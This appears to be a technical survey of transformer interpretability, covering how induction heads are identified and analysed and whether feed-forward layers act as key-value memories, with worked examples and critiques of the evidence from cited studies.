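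Positional information lets the model distinguish the two sequences, but the key at B still has no information about the token before it, so the model would have to move much of the sequence to the final position and compute there which token followed A. This is possible for short sequences but takes a lot of computation for long ones.

### Identifying induction heads by their behaviour

Weights are much harder to interpret in large models with feed-forward layers, so Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by two properties they could measure on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The first, prefix matching, means that the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The second, copying, means that the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Because the tokens are random, a head cannot pass the test by attending to words that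 usually go together.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, write the prefix-matching score as a formula. For a sequence of $L$ random tokens that appears twice in a row,

$$\text{prefix-matching score} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=L+1}^{2L} A_{i,\;i-L+1}$$

With $L = 50$, the usual choice in the software library TransformerLens, the token at position 60 first appeared at position 10, so the formula takes the attention from position 60 to position 11. The score is the average of 50 such weights. A perfect head scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014. Olsson and colleagues instead repeated 25 random tokens four times and averaged the result over ten sequences.

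Copying needs a separate measure because a head could attend to the right token and then lower that token's logit. Olsson and colleagues run the head on 25 random tokens and calculate its direct effect on the logits. They subtract the average effect and set negative values to zero. The score is based on the attended token's share of the total increase among the tokens in the sequence, rescaled to range from −1 to 1. It leaves out the head's effects through later layers, as Aoyama and colleagues point out for their version of the measure.

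The prefix-matching score is better than the copying score at identifying induction heads, because copying is common in transformers and most copying heads are not induction heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers removed heads from a model, starting with those with the lowest copying scores. The model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first removals, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute to it. The paper concludes that a high prefix-matching score is enough to identify an induction head. This is reasonable for a first search, but prefix matching alone cannot show that a head promotes the repeated token.

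Both scores vary continuously, so the number of induction heads in a model depends on where researchers set the threshold. Olsson and colleagues found a clear group of heads that scored far above chance, although this group was less sharply separated from the other heads in their large models than in their small ones.

### Do the weights implement the algorithm?

The behavioural definition does not specify a mechanism, but Elhage and colleagues had already tested the one described above in their two-layer model by calculating two sets of eigenvalues for each head. If that mechanism is correct, the matrix that compares the current token with each position's preceding token should have mostly positive eigenvalues, because identical tokens should match. So should the OV circuit, because the head copies. When they plotted how positive the two sets were, all the induction heads were in the extreme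 positive corner.

Elhage and colleagues first noticed these heads because of their large K-composition with the previous-token head, and the first set of eigenvalues in this test comes from the same K-composition term. They argue that the test is not circular, because they selected the heads by the size of the term, which does not determine its sign. Changing the sign of every entry in a matrix leaves its norm unchanged but makes all positive eigenvalues negative. A head with a matrix whose signs were all flipped would avoid the token after an earlier A, but it would have passed the same selection.

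The reply still holds despite the bug in the composition score, because the faulty score was still a norm and carried no information about sign. The selection did not use the induction heads' OV circuits at all, but positive OV eigenvalues are weaker evidence because most heads in the one-layer model had them too.

Olsson and colleagues later compared the two approaches across their small attention-only models. For each head, they combined its comparison matrices with all earlier heads, giving more weight to heads that mostly attended to the previous token, and added up the eigenvalues. The result correlated well with the prefix-matching score, and the copying score correlated well with the OV eigenvalues. This supports using the behavioural scores instead of reading weights in such models. They could not reverse-engineer the heads in models with feed-forward layers, so they could not make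 the same check there.

### How much the two-head account explains

Positive eigenvalues show that the heads can carry out the algorithm, but they may do other things as well. Scherlis tested this by replacing attention patterns in his two-layer models with idealised ones and measuring how much of the loss caused by removing a head each replacement recovered. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, a pattern that attends only to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%. Allowing for longer matches, where the head uses the last two tokens to find the right place, recovered another 10%.

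Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, also at Redwood, applied a stricter test to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Their method, path patching, keeps the real input on the paths that a hypothesis calls important and feeds a different text into all the others. Feeding different text through both of the model's induction heads changed the loss on an average token by 0.702. The researchers then restored only the paths in the simplest account:

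- the current token to the induction heads' queries
- the previous-token head to their keys
- the attended token to their values

These paths explained 28.2% of the effect. This is lower than Scherlis's result, partly because the test restricts queries, keys and values at once, and because it measures the absolute error on every token, so improvements on some tokens cannot offset losses on others.

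Part of the gap arises because several first-layer heads attend to their own position and add a transformed copy of the token there to the stream. The induction heads appear to use these copies as well as the original embedding. Including such paths raised the total to 48.6%. The account of the values alone improved from 64.1% to 86.2% and that of the queries from 48.7% to 72.6%, but that of the keys improved only from about 53% to 55.8%. That version of the key hypothesis ignored everything before the immediately preceding token, and the researchers inferred that the heads use this earlier information too. The two-head algorithm therefore describes the core of these heads well, but they also match longer contexts and take in information through more paths than the algorithm requires.

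### A second mechanism, through positions

Some models can produce the same behaviour through a different mechanism, which uses position embeddings and Q-composition. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of it in GPT-2. Because GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream, its heads can copy positions as well as tokens.

Ji-An and colleagues describe the steps. In A B C D A, an early head attends from the second A to the first one. Such a head is known as a duplicate-token head. It copies the first A's position, 1, into the stream at the second A. The induction head's query shifts this position forward by one, and matches the key at position 2. The shift is easy if the embedding stores position $p$ as points on a circle, because a fixed rotation then moves any position forward by one:

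$$\begin{bmatrix}\cos\theta & -\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\cos p\theta\\ \sin p\theta\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}\cos (p+1)\theta\\ \sin (p+1)\theta\end{bmatrix}$$

| Step in A B C D A | K-composition | Q-composition |
|---|---|---|
| The early head attends | from B to the A before it | from the second A to the first A |
| The early head writes | "the previous token is A", at B | "A was at position 1", at the second A |
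| The induction head's query represents | the token A | position 2 |
| The matching key represents | a preceding A | position 2 |
| The induction head copies | B | B |

A head of either kind can have a perfect prefix-matching score. Researchers can tell them apart by separately changing the information that reaches the keys and the queries. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) did this in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The induction heads' keys depended mainly on two previous-token heads, as in the standard mechanism. The researchers also looked for earlier heads that affected the queries but "did not find any significant effect".

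This does not rule out the position-based mechanism in GPT-2, since the test covered only one type of sentence in the smallest version of the model. But Olsson and colleagues mention their evidence briefly and do not present the measurements, so there is stronger support for the mechanism being possible than for GPT-2 relying on it. Models with rotary positions also cannot use the mechanism directly, because they do not add positions to the residual stream.

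### How many layers and how much capacity induction needs

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer model needs to be large. In their version of the task, the model must output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank symbol if there was none. A one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, an embedding of $m$ dimensions and $p$ bits of precision can solve this for sequences of length $n$ only if

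$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n)$$

This means that the product must grow at least in proportion to $n$. The result holds even for a vocabulary of three symbols.

The proof imagines two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has $k$ secret bits. Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice does not know which, and only she can send a message. She must send at least $k$ bits, since otherwise two different secrets would produce the same message. The two of them now build an input for the transformer by alternating Bob's symbols with Alice's bits. Bob writes "?" before the bit he wants and 0 before the others, and the sequence ends with another "?". If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the sequence is

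0 **1** ? **0** 0 **1** ?

with Alice's bits in bold. The earlier "?" comes just before Alice's second bit, so a model that solves the induction task outputs the bit that Bob wants.

In a one-layer model, the attention score on each of Alice's bits does not depend on Bob's symbols, so Alice can summarise her contribution to each head as an average vector and a number for its total weight. The summaries for all heads take up a total number of bits proportional to $hmp$. Bob can use them to finish the calculation, so they must contain at least $k$ bits, about half the length of the sequence. A second layer avoids this limit because the first layer can combine each of Alice's bits with the symbol before it, as a previous-token head does.

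A two-layer transformer needs only a constant number of heads and dimensions, and precision that grows with $\log n$, provided the vocabulary is no larger than $n$. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) had given an explicit construction with one head per layer. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that such a model needs no feed-forward layers, and that the first layer can choose where to attend by position alone and the second by content alone.

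The lower bound holds for any positional encoding and any function after the attention layer, including a feed-forward layer. But it applies only to models that solve the task exactly on every input, and it barely constrains models of ordinary size. The one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues typically had 12 heads and 768 dimensions. At 16 bits of precision, $hmp$ is about 147,000, far more than their context length of 2,048. The theorem shows that one-layer solutions must become much larger than two-layer ones as sequences get longer, but not that these models were too small to solve the task.

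Two layers are not always enough, because the two-layer constructions assume that the first layer can identify the previous position. For a model without positional encoding, *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) gives a three-layer construction whose first layer works out the positions.

Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *What One Cannot, Two Can*, extended the two-layer result to longer matches. They studied Markov chains of order $k$, random sequences in which the probability of the next token depends only on the last $k$ tokens. Each sequence has its own probabilities, so the model has to estimate them by finding every earlier occurrence of the last $k$ tokens and counting what came next. In A B C D B A A B, matching only the final B gives two candidates, C and A, while matching the final two tokens, A B, leaves only C. Earlier constructions for any $k$ needed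 either three layers or a number of heads that grew with $k$, but Ekbote and colleagues proved that two layers with one head each are enough.

In their construction, the first head attends to the $k$ preceding positions with weights proportional to powers of three, so that the average records the order of the tokens. For $k = 2$, the nearer token has a weight of 1/4 and the further one 3/4. At C in the example, the record is therefore ¼B + ¾A. The query at the final B has to describe the last two tokens, including the current one, in the same format. The feed-forward layer computes this query by removing the oldest token from the first head's record and adding the current one. The result is also ¼B + ¾A, so its similarity to the record at C is exactly 1. The third A has the tokens before it in the opposite order, so its record is ¼A + ¾B and the similarity is 0.6. The final B comes after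 two As, so its own record has a similarity of about 0.95. To separate such close values, the second head has to multiply them by a large constant before the softmax.

The theorem assumes relative positional encodings, feed-forward layers and a modified form of layer normalisation. The precision must grow with $k$ and the logarithm of the sequence length. The construction is approximate, with an error that shrinks as the sequence gets longer, and it needs $6S+3$ dimensions for a vocabulary of $S$ tokens. For 50,000 tokens that would be 300,003 dimensions, while GPT-2 small has 768, so a real language model could not use this construction as it stands.

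The theorem also does not show that training would find such a solution. Ekbote and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds an induction head for chains of order 1, but only in a reduced model where they fixed most weights in advance and trained the rest in two stages. For higher orders, their evidence is experimental. When they trained a two-layer model on chains of order 3, the first head's attention increased over the three preceding positions and dropped to zero beyond them, as in the construction.

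## The feed-forward layer written as a key-value memory

The framework of Elhage and colleagues leaves out feed-forward layers. The best-known account of these layers compares them to a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. A key determines when its pair is relevant, and the layer then adds the value to the residual stream. The algebra behind the comparison is exact, but we can learn little from it about what a trained layer contains.

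### The formula and a worked example

Geva and colleagues write the stream vector $x$ as a row and the feed-forward layer as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V = \sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

The key $k_i$ is the input vector of neuron $i$, and the value $v_i$ is its output vector. Both are fixed weights, whereas an attention head computes its keys and values from the text. Geva and colleagues set this formula beside that of a neural memory, a design from 2015 in which a network retrieves stored vectors:

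$$\mathrm{MN}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(xK^\top)\,V$$

The feed-forward layer differs from a key-value memory only in its non-linear function. Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues had already made a similar comparison in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (2019). They started from a layer that uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Replacing ReLU with softmax and removing the constant terms turns the layer into attention over a fixed set of keys and values.

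Take three neurons and the input $x = (1, 2)$:

| Key | Value | Match $x\cdot k_i$ | ReLU coefficient | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0.71 |
| (−1, 0) | (5, 5) | −1 | 0 | 0.04 |

The feed-forward layer writes $1\cdot(2,0) + 2\cdot(0,1) = (2, 2)$. The neural memory returns a weighted average of all three values, about $(0.69, 0.88)$.

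Softmax weights have a fixed sum, so adding a key-value pair reduces the weight on the others, whereas ReLU computes each pair's weight independently. If we add a fourth neuron with the key $(0,1)$ and the value $(0,0)$, the feed-forward layer still writes $(2,2)$. In the neural memory, the new pair takes 41% of the weight and the output shrinks to about $(0.41, 0.52)$.

A feed-forward layer can also retrieve nothing. For $x = (0,-1)$, no key has a positive match, so the layer writes zero. The neural memory's softmax weights must still sum to one, so it returns about $(2.96, 2.27)$. Most of this comes from the third value, even though the third key's match is exactly zero. Induction heads avoid the same problem by attending to the first token.

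Sukhbaatar and colleagues used the analogy to build models without feed-forward layers. They gave each attention head additional keys and values that stay the same for every text, and applied one softmax across these keys and the keys from the context. On enwik8, a test of predicting Wikipedia text character by character, their 114-million-parameter model matched a 209-million-parameter transformer at 0.98 bits per character. On text8, a second test, it was slightly worse, at 1.08 against 1.07. Models without the fixed vectors performed poorly. Models that kept a separate feed-forward layer and only replaced ReLU with softmax also did worse than the merged design. Geva and colleagues remark that rebuilding the layer in this way reveals little about what feed-forward layers do in an ordinary transformer.

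### Which vector is the key in a gated layer?

Most current models use gated feed-forward layers, usually a type called SwiGLU. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes each neuron in such a layer as having two vectors that read from the stream, a gate vector $g_i$ and an input vector $u_i$, and one that writes to it. The coefficient on the value is

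$$c_i = \mathrm{Swish}(x\cdot g_i)\,(x\cdot u_i), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Swish($z$) is close to zero when $z$ is very negative and close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive. If the match with the gate vector is 2 and the match with the input vector is 3, the coefficient is about 5.3. If the match with the input vector is −1 instead, the coefficient is about −1.8 and the neuron subtracts its value from the stream, which a ReLU neuron cannot do. Matches of −1 and −3 give a coefficient of about 0.8, so the coefficient can be positive even when the input points away from both vectors.

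Researchers disagree on which of the two vectors to call the key. *MemoryLLM* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) calls $u_i$ the key and treats the gate as an adjustment to its strength. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) uses the name for $g_i$, the vector inside the Swish function. The layer's output is the same either way, but neither vector alone determines when the neuron responds.

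Some gated neurons also fit the idea of retrieval poorly. *Understanding Gated Neurons* identifies "depletion" neurons, which have a key and a value in the algebraic sense but remove from the residual stream the direction that their gate vector detects.

### Why the algebra alone proves little

Any network with two weight matrices and a non-linear function between them has the key-value form, even if it is untrained or classifies images. Ye and colleagues compare feed-forward neurons with sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sparse sum of learned features. They call it "somewhat obvious" that the two perform the same operation, because both have this architecture. A single matrix can also be interpreted as a memory. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), a study of image generators, treats one layer's weights as a store of keys and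 values and notes that this does not change the computation.

The formula doesn't imply the more interesting claim, that each key-value pair is a separate memory that people can read. Suppose two neurons have the same key and the values $(5,5)$ and $(-5,-4)$. When both respond with a coefficient of 1, their combined output is $(0,1)$, which resembles neither value. Inspecting the neurons one at a time would therefore give the wrong idea of what the layer stores.

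A correlation between neuron activity and a recognisable property is not enough evidence either. Ye and colleagues tested how well simple classifiers could detect properties such as sentiment from a few feed-forward neurons. In a middle layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the average accuracy was 0.876, compared with 0.837 for a randomly initialised transformer. For Google's smaller Gemma-2-2B, the scores were 0.827 trained and 0.798 random. Most of the score on this test therefore does not depend on anything the model learned, although other measures may separate trained and random models better. Experiments on neurons are needed to test whether trained keys match recognisable patterns and whether the values fit them.

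### How much a matrix can store

A separate line of theory asks how many associations fit into a given number of weights. *Birth of a Transformer* describes a weight matrix as an associative memory, a sum of outer products. An outer product $u e^\top$ is a matrix that turns the vector $e$ into a multiple of the vector $u$. To store a set of associations in which each input token $x$ has an answer $a(x)$, give every input a vector $e_x$ of length 1 and every answer a vector $u_{a(x)}$ of length 1, and add up one outer product for each association:

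$$W = \sum_{x} u_{a(x)}\, e_x^\top, \qquad W e_x = u_{a(x)} + \sum_{x'\neq x} (e_{x'}\cdot e_x)\,u_{a(x')}$$

Looking up France returns the vector for Paris plus interference from every other country, in proportion to how much that country's vector overlaps with France's. If all the input vectors are perpendicular, there is no interference, but only $d$ perpendicular vectors fit in $d$ dimensions. Random vectors overlap slightly, typically by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and far more of them fit.

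The interference can stay small even when the number of associations $N$ is much larger than $d$. To choose an answer, the model compares $We_x$ with every $u_y$. The right answer scores about 1. For a wrong answer, each stored association contributes the product of two small overlaps, about $1/d$, with a random sign. Because the signs are random, the $N$ terms add up to only about $\sqrt{N}/d$ in magnitude. With $d = 1{,}000$ and 10,000 associations, that is about 0.1. A typical wrong answer's score reaches a magnitude of about 1 only when $N$ approaches $d^2$, the number of weights in the matrix.

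Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that this construction works for a number of associations close to $d^2$, up to logarithmic factors, provided that no two inputs have the same answer. The logarithms arise because the right answer has to beat the highest of all the wrong scores, not just a typical one. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) has since established the exact limit for any linear memory, however the weights are chosen:

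$$d^2 = 2N\log N$$

For $d = 1{,}000$, this allows about 46,500 associations, or one for every 21 or 22 weights. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) reaches the same threshold using a simplified version of the problem.

*Birth of a Transformer* points out that a single matrix must map the sum of two vectors to the sum of their outputs, so it cannot assign a new output to a combination. Adding weights does not remove this limitation, but non-linear functions do. Nichani and colleagues proved that a feed-forward layer with $m$ neurons can store close to $md$ associations, again up to logarithmic factors, and in this case several inputs may share an answer. They also trained small linear and feed-forward memories to at least 99% accuracy, and the largest number of associations stored grew with $d^2$ and $md$ respectively, as predicted.

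The outline of their proof is relevant to the objection above. Every key $w_i$ is random, and each value is a weighted sum over all the stored associations:

$$v_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x} h_k(w_i\cdot e_x)\,u_{a(x)}$$

Here $h_k$ is a particular polynomial of degree $k$. With enough neurons, looking up $x$ returns approximately $\sum_{x'} (e_x\cdot e_{x'})^k\,u_{a(x')}$. Raising the overlaps to the power $k$ suppresses interference. For $k = 3$, an overlap of 0.1 contributes only 0.001. The full proof uses a more elaborate version of this construction. The layer retrieves every association correctly, but no neuron is dedicated to a single association, and reading the values one at a time would reveal nothing about any particular fact. A layer can therefore be an efficient memory in this theory's sense without containing the separate, readable memories that the key-value interpretation suggests.

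### Attention matrices can store facts too

Nichani and colleagues also studied a one-layer transformer on a synthetic recall task. Each prompt contains a subject, such as France, and a relation, such as capital, among irrelevant tokens, and the model has to produce the answer. With $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, there are $SR$ facts. They proved that the model can reach 100% accuracy if the number of feed-forward parameters grows roughly in proportion to $SR$. It can also reach 100% without a feed-forward layer if the number of attention parameters grows at the same rate and the embedding has enough dimensions.

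Attention can combine the subject and the relation by addition. One head attends to "France" and raises the logits of every stored answer about France, including its capital and its president. Another attends to "capital" and raises the logits of all capitals. Paris receives both contributions, so its logit is the highest. A transformer that recalls facts therefore doesn't have to store them in its feed-forward layers, and researchers have to intervene on a given model to find out where it stores them.

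More recent papers examine whether other layers can use the facts a feed-forward layer stores. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) explicitly constructs such layers and finds a trade-off between how many facts they hold and how well a transformer can use them. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves a related limit. In a transformer block with a bilinear feed-forward layer, in which each coefficient is the product of two linear functions, about $F\log F$ feed-forward parameters are enough for $F$ facts, provided the attention layer delivers the subject and relation with little noise. The more sharply the feed-forward layer's output changes with its input, the less noise it tolerates. The paper's best construction needs at most three times as many parameters as a layer trained by gradient descent on the same number of facts. A construction based on the technique in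 Nichani and colleagues' full proof needs 15 to 63 times as many parameters as that best construction.

Training can reach similar efficiency in simple cases. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) reports that, for short sequences, a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent learns about $md$ facts, the best possible scaling. These results all use artificial facts and mostly random embeddings. They make it plausible that feed-forward layers store many facts, but they do not show how a language model trained on ordinary text arranges them.

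### Models built with explicit memories

Researchers have also tested the analogy by building models that contain an actual memory. If such a model works well, then lookup can do part of a feed-forward layer's job, but ordinary layers might do it another way.

An ordinary feed-forward layer computes the coefficient of every neuron for every token. Some models instead have a very large key-value memory from which each token uses only a few entries. The product-key memory that Lample and colleagues introduced in 2019 is an early example. It splits each query into two halves and compares each half with its own list of half-keys. Two lists of 1,000 half-keys define a million complete keys, but the search takes only 2,000 comparisons and a short final ranking. The memory layers that Berges and colleagues described in 2025 are a later example.

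#### MemoryLLM: feed-forward layers without context

Jaiswal and colleagues at Apple changed the input to the feed-forward layers instead of the layers themselves. In MemoryLLM, each feed-forward layer receives only the embedding of the current token, while attention still reads the residual stream. The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so each layer has only that many possible inputs. Whatever the layer's individual neurons do, engineers can calculate all its outputs in advance and store them in a lookup table.

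They trained models with about 250 million, 750 million and 1 billion parameters. After 50 billion tokens, a MemoryLLM with 737 million parameters had a perplexity of 22.1 on web text, against 19.7 for a standard transformer of the same size. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. With the tables in storage, only 245 million of the MemoryLLM's parameters remain active, and it did better than a standard model with 265 million parameters, which scored 23.2. The worse result at equal total size suggests that ordinary feed-forward layers depend on the context that attention has added to the stream. A hybrid version, with part of each layer's parameters in a module that reads the stream, came close to the standard 1.2-billion-parameter model with 704 million active parameters.

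Jaiswal and colleagues then scaled down the feed-forward output of their largest MemoryLLM and concluded that recall suffers more than reasoning. At half strength, accuracy fell from 51.6% to 31.7% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that they classed as recall, but only from 70.2% to 68.0% on PIQA, which tests physical common sense. That contrast is real, but some of the other comparisons are uninformative. On Winogrande, a reasoning test with two options per question, the full model scored 52.3%, so its accuracy could fall very little before reaching the 50% expected by chance.

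#### Graph Memory Transformer: movement between stored points

Zanarini, Ferrari and Lamma (2026), in *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)*, replaced the feed-forward layer in each of 16 blocks with 128 learned reference points and a table of transitions between them. Each block first estimates which points the token's vector is near, then uses the transitions and the vector itself to select a target. It scales the difference between the target and the starting point by a learned gate and adds the result to the residual stream. This model is a looser test of the key-value analogy than the others because its output is a displacement rather than a retrieved value.

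The model has 82.2 million parameters and reached a validation loss of 3.60, against 3.29 for a 103.0-million-parameter transformer with ordinary feed-forward layers. The transformer had an advantage in size, but its feed-forward layers were unusually small, with 1,050 neurons each instead of the 3,072 that are standard for a 768-dimensional model. The two models' accuracies were within two percentage points of each other on four zero-shot tests, though both models were close to chance on two of them. When Zanarini and colleagues disabled the memory in the trained model, the share of repeated four-word sequences in its output rose from 2% to 82%. The model clearly relies on its memory, but the comparison gives no evidence that this memory is as good as a feed-forward layer of the same size.

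#### Engram: tables of word sequences

The largest test comes from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, added a module called Engram at two layers of a 30-layer model. It works in three steps:

1. A fixed formula, called a hash, converts the last two and the last three tokens into row numbers in several large tables.
2. The module joins the vectors in those rows and computes a key and a value from them.
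3. It compares the key with the current residual stream to set a gate between 0 and 1, multiplies the value by the gate, and adds the result to the stream after a small further adjustment.

The gate is needed because the same words can have different meanings, and because unrelated word sequences sometimes share a row.

Cheng and colleagues compared their Engram model with a mixture-of-experts transformer, whose feed-forward layers were divided into experts like those of DeepSeek-V3. For the Engram model, they removed 17 of the 72 selectable experts in each layer and used the 5.7 billion parameters this freed for Engram tables. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion for each token and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. With Engram, the validation loss fell from 1.634 to 1.622. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose from 48.8% to 50.7%, but on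 PopQA, which asks about obscure people and works, it rose only from 19.2% to 19.4%. The gain on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, was larger, from 50.9% to 55.9%.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that, with the tables, the early layers don't have to piece together familiar phrases such as "Princess of Wales". By one measure of similarity, the vectors at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the comparison model. This result fits their explanation but doesn't test it directly.

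Lookup tables could not fully replace the experts. In smaller models, results were best when tables held 20–25% of the parameters that are inactive for any given token. When tables held about 60%, the loss was roughly the same as with no tables.

With Engram switched off, the trained model kept only 29% of its original performance on TriviaQA, but 93% on C3, a reading comprehension test. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the tables are the model's main store of facts, but caution that some of the drop may occur because the model never ran without Engram in training. The comparison model answered nearly as many TriviaQA questions with no tables at all, so where a model keeps its facts depends partly on what storage its designers provide.

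Engram is now part of a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters. DeepSeek (2026) announced the model in September, and the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), lists Engram among its architectural extensions. When Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set Engram's tables to zero in *Let the Gate Decide*, PopQA accuracy fell from 52.4% to 15.6%. The answers were still well formed but factually wrong.

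Chen and colleagues also recorded the gates. For "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", one gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". When they compressed the tables to about one bit per number, the model's answer changed from the correct one, Anthony Burgess, to Ellen Gilchrist. Researchers can trace such an error to particular rows because they can read the few tokens that select each row of an Engram table. An ordinary neuron's key is a direction in a stream that combines the outputs of all earlier layers, so researchers have to run text through the model to find out what the key responds to.

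## What activates feed-forward neurons and what they predict

Geva and colleagues ran a trained model's own training text through it to find out what its keys respond to. The model has 16 layers and 247 million parameters, and was trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Each feed-forward layer has 4,096 neurons, which makes 65,536 keys in total. The researchers sampled ten keys from each layer, or 160 in all.

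### Patterns in the texts that activate a key

For each sampled key $k_i$, "Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" computed the coefficient $\mathrm{ReLU}(x\cdot k_i)$ for every prefix of every sentence in the training data. "I love dogs", for example, has the prefixes "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". A single graduate student in natural language processing then examined each key's 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients, looking for patterns that occurred in at least three of them. The student labelled each pattern as shallow, such as a recurring word, or semantic, such as a recurring topic.

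The students found at least one pattern for every key, with an average of 3.6 per key. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted some pattern. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1–9 and semantic ones in layers 10–16. For example, one key in layer 1 responded most strongly to prefixes ending in "substitutes", while one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows that shared no obvious wording.

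A measurement that didn't rely on annotators supports this difference between layers. For 1,600 keys, the researchers removed one token from each of the top 50 prefixes and recorded how the coefficient changed. Removing the last token changed the coefficient more than removing the first, but removing the last token had less effect in the upper layers, so keys there depend less on the final word.

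The claim that every key has a pattern is weaker than it sounds, because a pattern had to appear in only three of 25 prefixes to count. Geva and colleagues argued that random sentences would rarely share a pattern, but they did not test this by giving the students random sets of prefixes. The patterns can also be loose. Most of the top prefixes for one key in layer 5 end in "press", but some are about pressing a button, others are about press conferences, and one describes a wrestling move. Two of the key's other top prefixes end in "switched".

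### Reading a value as a prediction

A value has as many dimensions as the residual stream, so researchers can multiply it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ as if it were the stream's final vector:

$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U v_i)$$

This vocabulary projection gives every token a probability. A positive neuron coefficient changes how strongly the value favours its top tokens over the rest, but not the order of the tokens. The method assumes that a direction in the residual stream means the same thing at every layer, but a value in an early layer may write information that affects the logits only after later layers process it.

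Geva and colleagues compared each value's top token with the token that actually followed the prefix that most strongly activated the corresponding key. The two matched close to 0% of the time in layers 1–10. From layer 11 on, the rate rose to as much as 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary.

In a layer of 4,096 neurons, 3.5% is about 143. Some neurons in the upper layers therefore seem to connect a pattern to a likely next word, but over 96% failed the test. A key and its value may still be related when a neuron fails, because a value that ranks the right token second also fails, and the right token's rank did improve in higher layers. However, the random baseline is too easy to beat because it treats all of the roughly 268,000 tokens as equally likely. Always guessing "the" would be right about 5% of the time in ordinary English text. The result supports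 a link between keys and values in part of the upper layers, but it does not show that these layers store what follows each pattern.

The clearest cases are among the 100 values that assign the highest probability to their top token. Of these, 97 were in layers 11–16, and for 46 the top token matched the continuation of at least one of the corresponding key's top 50 prefixes. One value predicted "part", and 92% of its key's prefixes continued with that word, including one that ended "owing in large".

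### Hundreds of neurons at a time

A neuron's own prediction may also be only weakly related to what its layer predicts. On 4,000 prefixes from text outside the training data, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons (about 410 to 2,050) were active at once. Suppose only two are active. One adds 3, 2 and 0 to the logits of "coffee", "tea" and "juice", and the other adds 0, 2 and 3. The sums are 3, 4 and 3, so the layer's top prediction is "tea", which is not the top prediction of either neuron.

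In every feed-forward layer, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every single neuron in at least about 68% of cases. When at least one neuron agreed with the layer, the predicted token was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the input had fewer than five tokens in 43%. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual neurons may store only very common patterns.

Layers combine in a similar way. A feed-forward layer usually left the residual stream's top prediction unchanged. When the prediction did change, it rarely became the layer's own top token. More often it became a compromise, a token that neither the stream nor the layer had ranked first. The researchers guessed that the layer might be suppressing the stream's top prediction, but later results did not support this.

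### Values that promote concepts

Matching a single next token is a narrow test, because a value might favour a whole group of related words. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, examined the 30 tokens that each value favoured most. If a neuron has coefficient $c_i$ and the unembedding vector of token $w$ is $e_w$, the neuron multiplies that token's probability, before rescaling, by

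$$\exp(c_i\, e_w\cdot v_i)$$

With a coefficient of 2, the factor is about 2.7 for a token with $e_w\cdot v_i = 0.5$ and about 0.37 for a token with $e_w\cdot v_i = -0.5$.

Annotators examined ten sampled values per layer from the same Wikipedia model and from GPT-2 small, looking for patterns in at least four of each value's top 30 tokens. The top tokens for one GPT-2 value included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and those for another included "which", "whose" and "who". This time, the annotators also examined random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real values, as a control. In the Wikipedia model, they linked 55.1% of the top tokens for real values to a concept, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%.

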